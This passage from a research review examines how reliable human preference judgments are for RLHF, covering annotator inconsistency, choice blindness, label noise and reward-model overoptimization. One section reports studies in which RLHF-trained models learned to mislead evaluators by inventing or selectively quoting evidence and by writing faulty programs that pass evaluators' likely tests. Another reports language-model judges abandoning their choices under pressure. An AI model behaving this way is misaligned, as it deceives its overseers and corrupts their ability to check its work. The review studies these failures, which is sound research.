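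- Constructed preferences (14 cases). One person gave a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54, perhaps finding it balanced one time and evasive the other.
- Measurement artifacts, meaning failures of the rating process (4 cases). A model repeated the user's message word for word, and the same person gave this 47 and 1.
- Genuine but unsettled preferences (1 case). One person rated a model's agreement with a political statement at 63 and 85.

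Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by judgment, considering the kind of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such an exchange. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks. They take this pattern as evidence that the types are meaningful, but content was one of the things they considered when sorting. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores, and that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

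Some of the gaps may come from the scale. A person who gives a greeting 50 and later 100 may have found nothing wrong with it either time, but been unsure whether a faultless greeting is average or perfect. The score of 10 is harder to explain this way. If the same person had to choose between the greeting and a string of nonsense, they would almost certainly pick the greeting every time.

The time between the ratings is also unclear. PRISM's survey and conversations together took 70 minutes on average, so most repeats were probably less than an hour apart. Others may have been on the same screen, because the two answers in later turns came from one model and could be identical. In one of the 44 cases, the rated answer replies to a participant's thanks for investment advice, a message the participant is unlikely to have typed in two separate conversations. Different scores for two copies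 on one screen are strange, but they don't show whether opinions last. The 44 cases also can't show how often people rate identical answers consistently, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for their inconsistency.

### The same request in other words

Ghafouri and colleagues judged the two prompts to be equivalent in three of the seven PluriHarms pairs. People's ratings of the two prompts in these pairs differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 observations (16.7%), and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. In the other four pairs, people rated the supposedly milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points in 31 of 392 observations.

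The most extreme case involved two requests for ways to raise a nuclear reactor's output while defeating its safety systems. One participant rated the first 100 and the second 0. Participants on average also rated the first as worse, at 80 compared with 65. The first request included the phrase "ignoring alarms", while the second was about maximizing power output, which someone with no engineering knowledge could take for a question about efficiency. It is debatable whether this is a framing effect or a reasonable reading of different words.

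Two requests about finding weaknesses in software had almost the same average ratings, 48 and 49, but 22% of participants rated them more than 30 points apart. The averages were close because individual differences in each direction canceled out. For another pair, harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of participants gave ratings that far apart.

Of the 47 large gaps, 42 come from two pairs of technical prompts that a single researcher judged equivalent. A follow-up survey of 15 people found shifts of at least 15 points in two of them (about 13%). This is weak evidence that wording changes harm ratings, but most of the large gaps occur where the survey research would lead us to expect them, on questions most people lack the knowledge to answer, such as how dangerous a given instruction about boron levels is.

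### Consistency and severity

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that more consistent annotators judge prompts more severely. When they split the PluriHarms annotators at the median "inconsistency ratio", the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. The correlation between the ratio and average severity was −0.65. They conclude that weighting all annotators equally makes the combined judgment more permissive.

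The ratio divides the variance of a person's ratings across all prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected if the same person's ratings were grouped at random. It therefore does not measure whether someone gives the same prompt the same rating twice. The prompts on a theme range from fairly innocent to clearly malicious, so a careful annotator should give them different scores, but these differences count as inconsistency in the ratio.

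Someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent in this sense and also as severe as possible. Dividing by each person's overall spread is meant to correct for such habits, though the ratio is undefined in this extreme case. The correction works less well for someone who gives 100 to anything that sounds dangerous and low scores to a few harmless questions. That person's ratings vary considerably overall but hardly at all within most themes, so the person looks very consistent. This may explain part of the link between consistency and severity.

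The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators who decided by majority whether each prompt was harmful. Panels from the more consistent half disagreed with panels from the whole group on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half disagreed on 11. Ghafouri and colleagues state that removing inconsistent annotators flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This figure appears to add the two results, since 17 plus 11 is 28, or 18.7% of 150. Keeping only the more consistent half would change 17 verdicts, or 11%. Keeping a random half would also change some verdicts, because so many of the prompts are borderline.

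### Objections, and a cheaper test

Inattention could explain these inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that PluriHarms participants who failed attention checks had been excluded, and that the rest rated clear cases sensibly but gave very different ratings to equivalent borderline prompts. This is a fair reply, although clear cases, such as a harmless question about a banker's degree, take less attention to rate than borderline ones. For PRISM, they point to the link between content and type of inconsistency, but their own sorting partly created that link.

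Another objection is that models trained with RLHF work well. The researchers offer three possible explanations, without claiming to know which is right: the faulty judgments may not matter in ordinary use, models may learn robust patterns despite them, or the evaluations may share the same faults. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that removing or downweighting inconsistent judgments improves a reward model, and that the effect on trained models is an open question.

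They argue that noise models could handle the problem only by representing systematic errors, such as a reaction to certain words, as well as random ones. They also argue that the issue still matters when models are trained on verifiable rewards, because developers still need human judgments on contested questions.

They propose building retests into annotation. In the cheapest version, annotators see 5% to 8% of their items again, either in a later session or at least 20 items later. On a project with 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. More expensive versions add reworded items, reversed orders, a second round after one or two weeks, and interviews about how annotators understood the criteria. They suggest a minimum of 15 to 20 repeated items per person, which is enough to catch most people who answer at random but not to rank the others by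 consistency. An annotator who makes the same choice 75% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 64% to 86% on 16 items.

### From scores to comparisons

Most of the data from PRISM and PluriHarms are scores, while the reward models that OpenAI and Anthropic trained in 2022 learned from choices between answers. The data therefore bear only indirectly on RLHF as those companies practiced it then, especially those from PluriHarms, whose participants did not rate answers. Scores can also be less stable than choices. If someone gives two answers 80 and 60 one day and 60 and 40 the next, both scores have fallen by 20 points but the preferred answer is the same. Choices can be less stable when the scores are close, since a change from 52 and 50 to 50 and 52 reverses the preference. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's slider adds some noise within each person's scores.

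When several annotators judge the same pair of answers, they often disagree about which is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual judgments behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences between scores. Setting aside pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference, annotators favored different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

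The researchers then read a sample of these pairs and identified likely causes, often more than one per pair:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects annotators' individual tastes more than error. For example, annotators disagreed about whether a 356-word or a 53-word answer to a question about gold and silver necklaces was better. Another user asked a model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server and the other imitated its command prompt, so annotators may have interpreted the request differently.

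Their evidence supports part of that conclusion, because it shows that the answers usually differed in ways reasonable people could disagree about. But the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts and did not ask the annotators again, so they could not distinguish someone who prefers short answers from someone who could go either way about length. The pairs most likely to reflect real disagreement are those in which annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, which made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

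PluriHarms contains some evidence of stable differences between people. Li and colleagues found that safety models predicted harm ratings better after researchers adapted them to the individual annotator, which would not happen if people differed only by chance. Part of the improvement may come from learning how strict or lenient each annotator is. Demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings on their own, and about 7% when the researchers allowed traits to interact. If there are groups of like-minded annotators, they do not follow these traits closely.

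Participants in PRISM first stated which qualities mattered to them in a model, such as factuality or creativity. These statements correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular model. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task might explain this. One would also expect a weak correlation if people partly constructed their preferences as they answered.

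### Asking again three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small retest of actual comparisons. Participants read pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored personal information. Participants rated one answer as much better or slightly better, or rated the two as about the same. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

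| First judgment | Same answer preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

The overall match rate of 68% is well above chance but well below the 100% expected if people were split into camps with firm preferences. People choosing at random would have matched only about 41% of the time, because a second judgment of "about the same" did not count as a match and such judgments made up 18% of the main dataset. Ignoring ties, the 68% rate fits people who always have a lasting preference and record it correctly 80% of the time. It fits equally well if they have a lasting preference on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest.

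The difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, since the data cover only ten people and 75 comparisons. Its direction fits the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts that people waver less when one answer is much better. The difference also lends some support to Anthropic's decision to discard the weakest preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* went further and tested its own reward model only on strong preferences.

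These participants had some advantages over ordinary annotators. They knew what they had wanted to find out, and the researchers had chosen pairs of substantially different answers. Annotators who judged similar answers to strangers' requests twice could well be less consistent, though consistency might be much higher on questions with a clear right answer.

### When people agree

Annotators often disagree about whether either answer is noticeably better. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, had six people judge the same 120 pairs of answers and excluded one who agreed less with the rest. The remaining five agreed only moderately, but in 63% of their disagreements one person had called a tie and the other had chosen an answer. When both chose an answer, their average Cohen's κ was 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.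 If both answers were chosen equally often, that would mean agreement on 84% of pairs. A form that forces a choice would turn many of the ties into arbitrary preferences, which nobody could later distinguish from real ones.

Annotators can agree very closely when the question is narrow or the differences between answers are large. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators judged whether a user's known preference applied to a new situation, and they agreed on 99.25% of 400 cases. They agreed less often about which replies were acceptable. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and the average correlation between them was 0.967. This suggests that a 100-point scale does not by itself make judgments erratic, but the answers came from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and probably differed in quality far more than two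 answers from a modern assistant would.

Tiwari also had two language models score each answer three times. One model gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, and the other did so for 92%. Their scores correlated only weakly with the human averages, at 0.28 and 0.34, so a judge can be highly consistent without applying the same standard as people.

Averages over many people can be stable even if each person's choices are inconsistent. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertisements in chatbot answers, reports that two random halves of its human judgments gave nearly the same overall preferences, with reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966. If everyone in two groups of 500 people chooses option A with probability 0.6, both groups will favor A by about the same margin, whether people choose it for reasons they would stand by or only because it appeared first on the screen.

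## Experiments on annotators: does the task capture what they think?

Asking people the same question again can show whether a judgment lasts, but not what produced it. To study the causes, researchers have changed the task, the answers or what annotators believed, and found that the judgments changed.

### Defending an answer they had rejected

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly showed them the rejected face as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had not made. This failure to notice the swap is known as choice blindness. In later experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals.

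*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to RLHF. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, a site for finding research participants, each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 data. After ten of the choices, participants saw a new page that presented an answer as the one they had chosen, and were asked why it was better. On four of those pages, it was the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

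One pair of answers addressed why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the answer that explained the link with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and sun, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

The swaps changed only what participants saw after choosing. An ordinary annotation project would have recorded the first click, so the 91% of swaps that passed without objection is not an error rate for preference data. It matters for the first link if it means that people had no real preference when they clicked. The explanations they wrote, which language models sorted, are the best evidence on this:

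| What the explanation referred to | Swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 |
| Content of the answer originally chosen | 69 |
| Content of the answer shown in its place | 42 |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 |

In the 69 cases, people gave reasons that fit their original choice while looking at a different answer. They apparently remembered something about why they made that choice, which is hard to explain if they had no preference. In the 42 cases, people seem more likely to have made up their reasons on the spot, but they may also have had a preference and forgotten which text it was for. The page showed only one answer, with no letter to identify it, and some pairs may have been quite similar, since Wu required only that the texts differ by a little over a tenth of their length.

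Eleven participants objected at least once, and nine others noticed the swaps without objecting and described them in a questionnaire afterwards. Workers who need good approval ratings to get jobs have some reason not to object.

Failing to notice a swap is therefore weak evidence that no preference existed. A better test would show both answers again and ask for a new choice, which Wu did not do. In earlier choice blindness studies, swapping faces affected people's later choices, and reversing their political answers shifted their voting intentions. Those preferences were evidently open to change, even if people had held them before the swap.

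### Language models and corrupted labels

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models acting as judges. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices, and Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other answer. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Unlike the human participants, the models still had access to both answers and their own explanations. When Wu didn't ask for explanations, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still almost never accepted the claim.

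The models did much worse when Wu openly disagreed with them. In this test, Wu stated the model's choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and the model should reconsider. Across the thirteen models with usable results, the median model abandoned its choice 91.4% of the time. Abandoning a choice under pressure is a different problem from failing to notice a false statement about it, and a fix for one might not help the other. The set included small and older models such as GPT-4o-mini, so these rates are a poor guide to the strongest current judges.

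Wu also trained reward models on Anthropic's data after reversing some of the labels at random. For the smaller of two models, reversing 10% of the labels reduced accuracy on test comparisons by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% reduced it by 4.5 points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Wu argues that this damage is hard to see from accuracy, the usual measure.

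The Bradley–Terry model predicts much of this pattern. Random errors, such as those from careless annotation, narrow the gap between two scores, but accuracy depends only on which score is higher. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact.

With half the labels reversed, the data contained no information about which answers people preferred. Using the resulting reward model to choose the best of 64 answers worked no better than choosing at random, although its scores for the chosen answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew. It also tended to score longer answers higher (rank correlation 0.39), so training on choices with no preference behind them can still produce a reward model that favors some kinds of answers. But Wu's program reversed these labels,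 so the experiment cannot measure how many of annotators' own labels are unreliable.

### Scores against choices

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had Mechanical Turk workers judge the same 500 pairs of answers in two ways. One group scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, while the other picked the better answer in each pair or called the two equal. The preferences implied by the scores conflicted with the direct choices on about 59% of pairs.

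Most of these conflicts were mild. On 45% of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, while the two methods produced opposite winners on only 14%. Someone can give two answers a 6 and then slightly prefer one without contradicting themselves, because a seven-point scale has little room for small differences.

The two groups also contained different people, 13 in each, so ordinary disagreement explains some of the conflict and may explain nearly all of it. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's direct choice with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, the two methods agree 63.1% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the second figure compares two panels of three, which should agree more often than one person agrees with a panel. Still, the 59% figure cannot show that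 individuals change their minds when the method changes.

The form of feedback affected which system looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both from GPT-3.5, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. People then judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model. In direct comparisons, using the choice-trained model to select answers raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the score-trained model. When people scored the answers separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively. A developer who tests a model with the same form of feedback used to train it may therefore overestimate the improvement.

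### Confident mistakes

Annotators may judge accuracy by how an answer sounds. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of 900 texts and another mark specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on overall quality would therefore penalize factual errors only weakly.

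The researchers then gave models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority. They checked a sample of 300 texts for each type of error themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers' judgments. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive texts. The crowdworkers found more errors in cautious texts than in texts written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer.

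This is a failure of the second link. The crowdworkers had instructions to look for false statements, and nothing suggests that they preferred confident falsehoods, but their marks reflected tone as well as accuracy. However, the researchers knew what they were testing, so their own checks were not a neutral standard. Assertiveness also correlated with quality ratings (0.68), but Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether assertiveness raised the ratings or better answers sounded more assertive.

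Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when training rewards answers for looking right. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known solutions. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to check it. They could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

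| Training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Increase in wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Reading: general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming: simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 18.3 points |

Evaluators approved outputs more often in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first case, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed between the two options. The trained models made up or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed the tests evaluators were likely to try. This resembles the "deceptive inflation" that Lang and colleagues derived mathematically, in which training favors work that looks better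 to the annotator than it is.

The programming result is less direct evidence about RLHF than the reading results, because its reward did not come from human comparisons. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators mostly tried a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with people's judgments almost as strongly as two people's judgments correlated with each other (0.59 compared with 0.63).

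The time limits also mattered, since evaluators with an hour might have caught many of the errors. The models were also small and often failed. Current models make fewer mistakes on such tasks, though the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, so the effects can't be assumed to be the same size for current models.

### What annotators expect the model to do

Annotators can see everything on the screen and still disagree because they expect different behavior from the AI system. For example, a self-driving car might have a choice between a short road along a cliff and a longer one inland. Someone who trusts the car's driving might prefer the cliff road, while someone with the same values but less trust would prefer the inland road.

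Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested this with a driving simulator. They randomly assigned people to see a video of the car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both clips of each pair, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other.

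The final analysis included 138 of the 259 recruits, 46 in each group, and only the answers they gave with extremely high confidence. Those who had seen the crashes favored cautious driving slightly more than those who had seen good driving. In random pairs with one person from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crashes gave the more cautious answers 31 percentage points more often than the other did. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

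The participants' expectations may have been wrong, and wrong expectations can make training worse. Dandekar and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid with cliffs, using preferences generated from different assumptions about how often the agent would slip. An agent that never slipped scored 7.92 on average when the assumption was correct, and 3.47 when the assumption was that it moved at random half the time. Results generally got worse the further the assumption was from the truth, though not in every case. The researchers did not train a car on the participants' choices.

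Similarly, an annotator who expects a chatbot to invent facts might prefer a cautious answer to a direct one, even when both are correct. The recorded choice would then reflect both what the annotator thinks makes a good answer and what they expect the chatbot to do. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators a representative sample of the system's current behavior. They consider it manipulation to show only its successes or only its failures, because this would influence annotators' choices by giving them a false picture of the system.

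Annotators may also choose answers to teach the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies which found that people sometimes override their own judgment to teach an AI system a norm. Such a choice still expresses a preference about what the system should learn, but the annotator might rather receive the other answer.

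### Training people to fit the formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to choose the way a mathematical model of preferences assumes, whereas researchers usually adjust the model to fit people. Their participants watched a delivery vehicle move around a grid, losing a point for each move and gaining 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its goal. One clip might show the vehicle collecting a coin while heading the wrong way, and another might show it heading straight for the goal. RLHF usually assumes that people prefer the clip in which the vehicle earns more points, which here is the first. Without training, participants' choices were closer to judging clips by the quality of the vehicle's decisions, which favors the second.

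The researchers tried three ways to influence the choices:

- They displayed each clip's score under one of the two standards, without telling people to use it. With about 40 people in each group, choices moved toward whichever standard was on display.
- They taught people to calculate one of the scores. With ten people in each group, choices again moved toward the standard taught. When people then judged a different game, only the training in counting points still had an effect.
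- They changed the question. With nine people in each group, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices slightly toward points earned, compared with asking which path people preferred. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect.

In a follow-up with random events in the game, a new wording meant to elicit a third standard significantly moved choices toward a different one, so rewording a question can have unintended effects. These were small studies of a simple game. The researchers also note that their standards mostly coincide when a chatbot gives a single answer. The differences would matter more for an AI agent that works through many steps.

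These interventions could measure people's preferences or create new ones, depending on whether the goal stays fixed. Here the researchers had told everyone how many points each event was worth, so the goal was known, and the interventions changed only how people turned it into choices. The researchers could also check whether a reward learned from the choices led to good play, and it usually did. But in one case, training people to count points made their choices fit the formula better while the rewards learned from those choices performed worse, so a closer fit is not enough to show better measurement.

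Questions about political balance or harm have no table of points. If training changes how annotators judge them, it may have corrected a misreading or replaced their opinions with the trainer's, and the recorded choices would look the same either way. In Coyne's terms, replacing their opinions is no problem when annotators are extending the designers' judgment, but it defeats the purpose when their choices are supposed to carry the public's authority.

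### Changing the task

The best-tested remedy is to split a broad question into narrower ones. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, asked annotators to rank answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan answers the request more fully, but a refusal is safer. An annotator asked only which answer is better overall has to decide how much each quality counts, and nobody records that decision.

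The researchers also had annotators judge the same answers with one overall question. Annotators agreed with one another on 61.7% of these overall judgments, compared with 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety when they judged the two separately. In spot checks, researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but less than 80% of the overall ones. A policy trained on the overall judgments became more helpful, but its safety improved much less than that of a policy trained on the separate judgments.

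Some of the improvement in agreement may have come from clearer definitions, because annotators who answered separate questions also checked each answer against 14 categories of harm. Separating the questions also means that someone other than the annotators must decide the trade-off. Dai and colleagues did this by setting a limit on harm for the policy to meet during training.

Allowing ties helps only if developers use them. In Bansal and colleagues' study, 31% of the pooled direct choices were ties, but the researchers removed them from the training data because reward models trained on choices could not learn from them. A tie is also different from not knowing, since an annotator may believe that two answers about a drug dose are equally good or may have no idea which is right. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offered a "can't tell" option and excluded those responses, which keeps guesses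 out of the data. Counting these responses by topic would also show developers where they need annotators with more knowledge.

Expertise may not help much without enough time. In Wen and colleagues' study, student programmers could run the code but still misjudged nearly half of the trained model's programs. The correct answers to the reading questions came from panels of three to five people with no time limit, so people could evidently do the task under better conditions. Longer checks cost more, so developers could reserve them for answers where a mistake would be serious or hard to see.

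AI tools could help annotators check answers, but a tool that detects planted errors may miss those that training produces. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. In earlier work, researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed programs, and the detector identified them with a score of 99.3% on a measure where chance is 50%. It did no better than chance on the misleading outputs that emerged from ordinary RLHF.

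## Experiments on what reward models learn

Annotators can be hasty, misinformed or unsure, but a reward model's training treats every recorded choice as correct. The model can fail to learn these choices, or it can learn poor choices accurately. Most experiments on what reward models learn look for the first problem, and the best-known one is designed so that the second cannot occur.

### Accurate predictions on familiar answers

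A reward model is calibrated if annotators choose the higher-scoring answer as often as the gap between the scores predicts. Bai and colleagues checked this on comparisons not used in training. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, so annotators chose the higher-scoring answer a little more often than predicted.

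This is good evidence that the reward models had learned to predict the annotators' choices, at least for answers like those in the training data. A test on held-back choices does not measure whether the choices themselves were good.

Calibration also helps explain why accuracy fell from 74% to 70% and then 67% as Anthropic's assistant improved. A calibrated reward model would predict 74% of choices correctly if every pair of answers had a score gap of 1.05 points, and 67% if the gap were 0.71 points. Two good answers tend to have similar scores, so accuracy could fall this far without the reward model getting any worse. Bai and colleagues mention that good answers are hard to tell apart, and also that the training data contained few very good ones. More comparisons of good answers would help with this shortage, but doubling the number of helpfulness comparisons in general added at most about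 one percentage point of accuracy.

### Scores that rise faster than quality

Held-out comparisons involve answers similar to those in the reward model's training data, so they cannot show whether reinforcement learning will find new kinds of answers that the reward model scores too highly.

To look for such mistakes, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and used the other only to check its answers. The two scores rose together until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, because the policy had begun to benefit from errors peculiar to one half of the data. Larger reward models were more robust to this than smaller ones.

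Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may share weaknesses, so agreement between them doesn't show that either is right. Both would learn any mistake the annotators had in common.

They also had annotators compare versions of the policy from different points in training. The policy improved, but by significantly less than the reward model's scores predicted. Much of the shortfall arose because in training the policy wrote only the final reply in a conversation that other models had produced, while in the test the models being compared had written the earlier replies too. Another possible reason is that score differences don't add up as the Bradley–Terry model requires.

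### An answer about US elections

One pair of answers shows how hard it can be to identify the fault. A user asks how US presidential elections work. One answer admits to not knowing and suggests using Google. The other gives a fluent explanation but says there are 270 electors and a candidate needs 250 to win, when the correct numbers are 538 and 270. Anthropic's reward models scored the second answer much higher.

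The pair comes from a set of test comparisons on which the largest reward model chose correctly 86% of the time. It was one of three pairs that the model got wrong with great confidence, each time preferring a polished but misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance. Bai and colleagues point out that people wrote the answers in this example, whereas the reward models had trained only on answers written by language models. On this account, the model failed because the text was unfamiliar.

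The other possibility is that the reward model had learned its lesson correctly. Anthropic's annotators, who often chose replies with dead links, might have chosen the fluent answer too. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need judgments of the same pair both from ordinary annotators and from people with the time and knowledge to check it:

| Most ordinary annotators choose | Careful experts choose | Reward model favors | Likely explanation |
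|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B | It failed to learn the annotators' judgment |
| B | A | B | It learned a poor judgment accurately |
| B | A | A | It learned a better rule from other comparisons |

Developers usually have only the data in the first and third columns, so they can see when a reward model's judgments differ from its annotators', but the case in the second row looks to them like success.

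### Putting a reward model in the place of people

Measuring overoptimization directly would take an enormous number of human judgments, because researchers would need new ones at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model in place of people. They took InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters, and treated its scores as the truth, calling it the gold reward model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized answers against a small reward model and used the gold model to check whether the answers were actually improving.

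They optimized with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Best-of-n sampling doesn't train the policy further, but it still changes the distribution of answers. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the original policy is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, using natural logarithms.

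The results are simplest in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. Bai and colleagues had already found that their reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to $d$ for much of training. They explained that, for small changes to a policy, the reward grows in proportion to the size of the change, while the KL divergence grows with its square. Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes about four times the KL divergence. But this relation describes the score used in training, which can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving.

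Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rose at first and then fell. Two formulas fit the curves well, one for best-of-n sampling and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the original policy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how quickly answers improve at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly overoptimization reduces that improvement. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method.

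As an illustration, take $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$ for best-of-n sampling. The gain is greatest at $d=\alpha/2\beta=2.5$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta=1.25$. That corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}\approx4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20, where it equals $\beta d\approx1.79$. It falls back to zero at a KL divergence of about 148. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimization under both methods.

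The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results well when they tested it on samples of up to 60,000. Larger reward models gave higher peaks and slower declines. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from optimization but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence.

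One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, a small reward model picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked a description of a tornado full of sharp debris, which it scored much higher than the sponge (0.90 compared with 0.23), while the gold model's score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Single questions don't follow the average trend closely, but this one also shows that the gold model's scores can differ from a person's judgment of what makes a good answer.

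### Why the true score falls, and what the experiment leaves out

Gao and colleagues attribute the curve to two forms of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The first comes from random error. The highest-scoring answer usually owes its score partly to being good and partly to a lucky error. If the errors vary as much as the true scores and both follow a bell curve, only half of the predicted gain will be real. Random error makes the improvement smaller than it appears, but it can't make the answers worse.

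The first cause does not fully explain the decline. Optimization also produces answers unlike any in the training data, and a pattern that held in that data, such as longer answers being better, may no longer hold for them. Gao and colleagues think this is the main reason the gold score falls.

The gold model stands in for an annotator for whom the first two links hold perfectly. It always gives the same label to the same pair, with no errors from misread instructions or lack of time. The experiment therefore isolates the third link, and shows that optimization can go wrong even when every label is correct by the standard the researchers are trying to reach. Gao and colleagues say that their design leaves out a further source of overoptimization, the mismatch between labels and what people intend. They also warn that reward models may share errors, so results with a gold model might not carry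 over to people.

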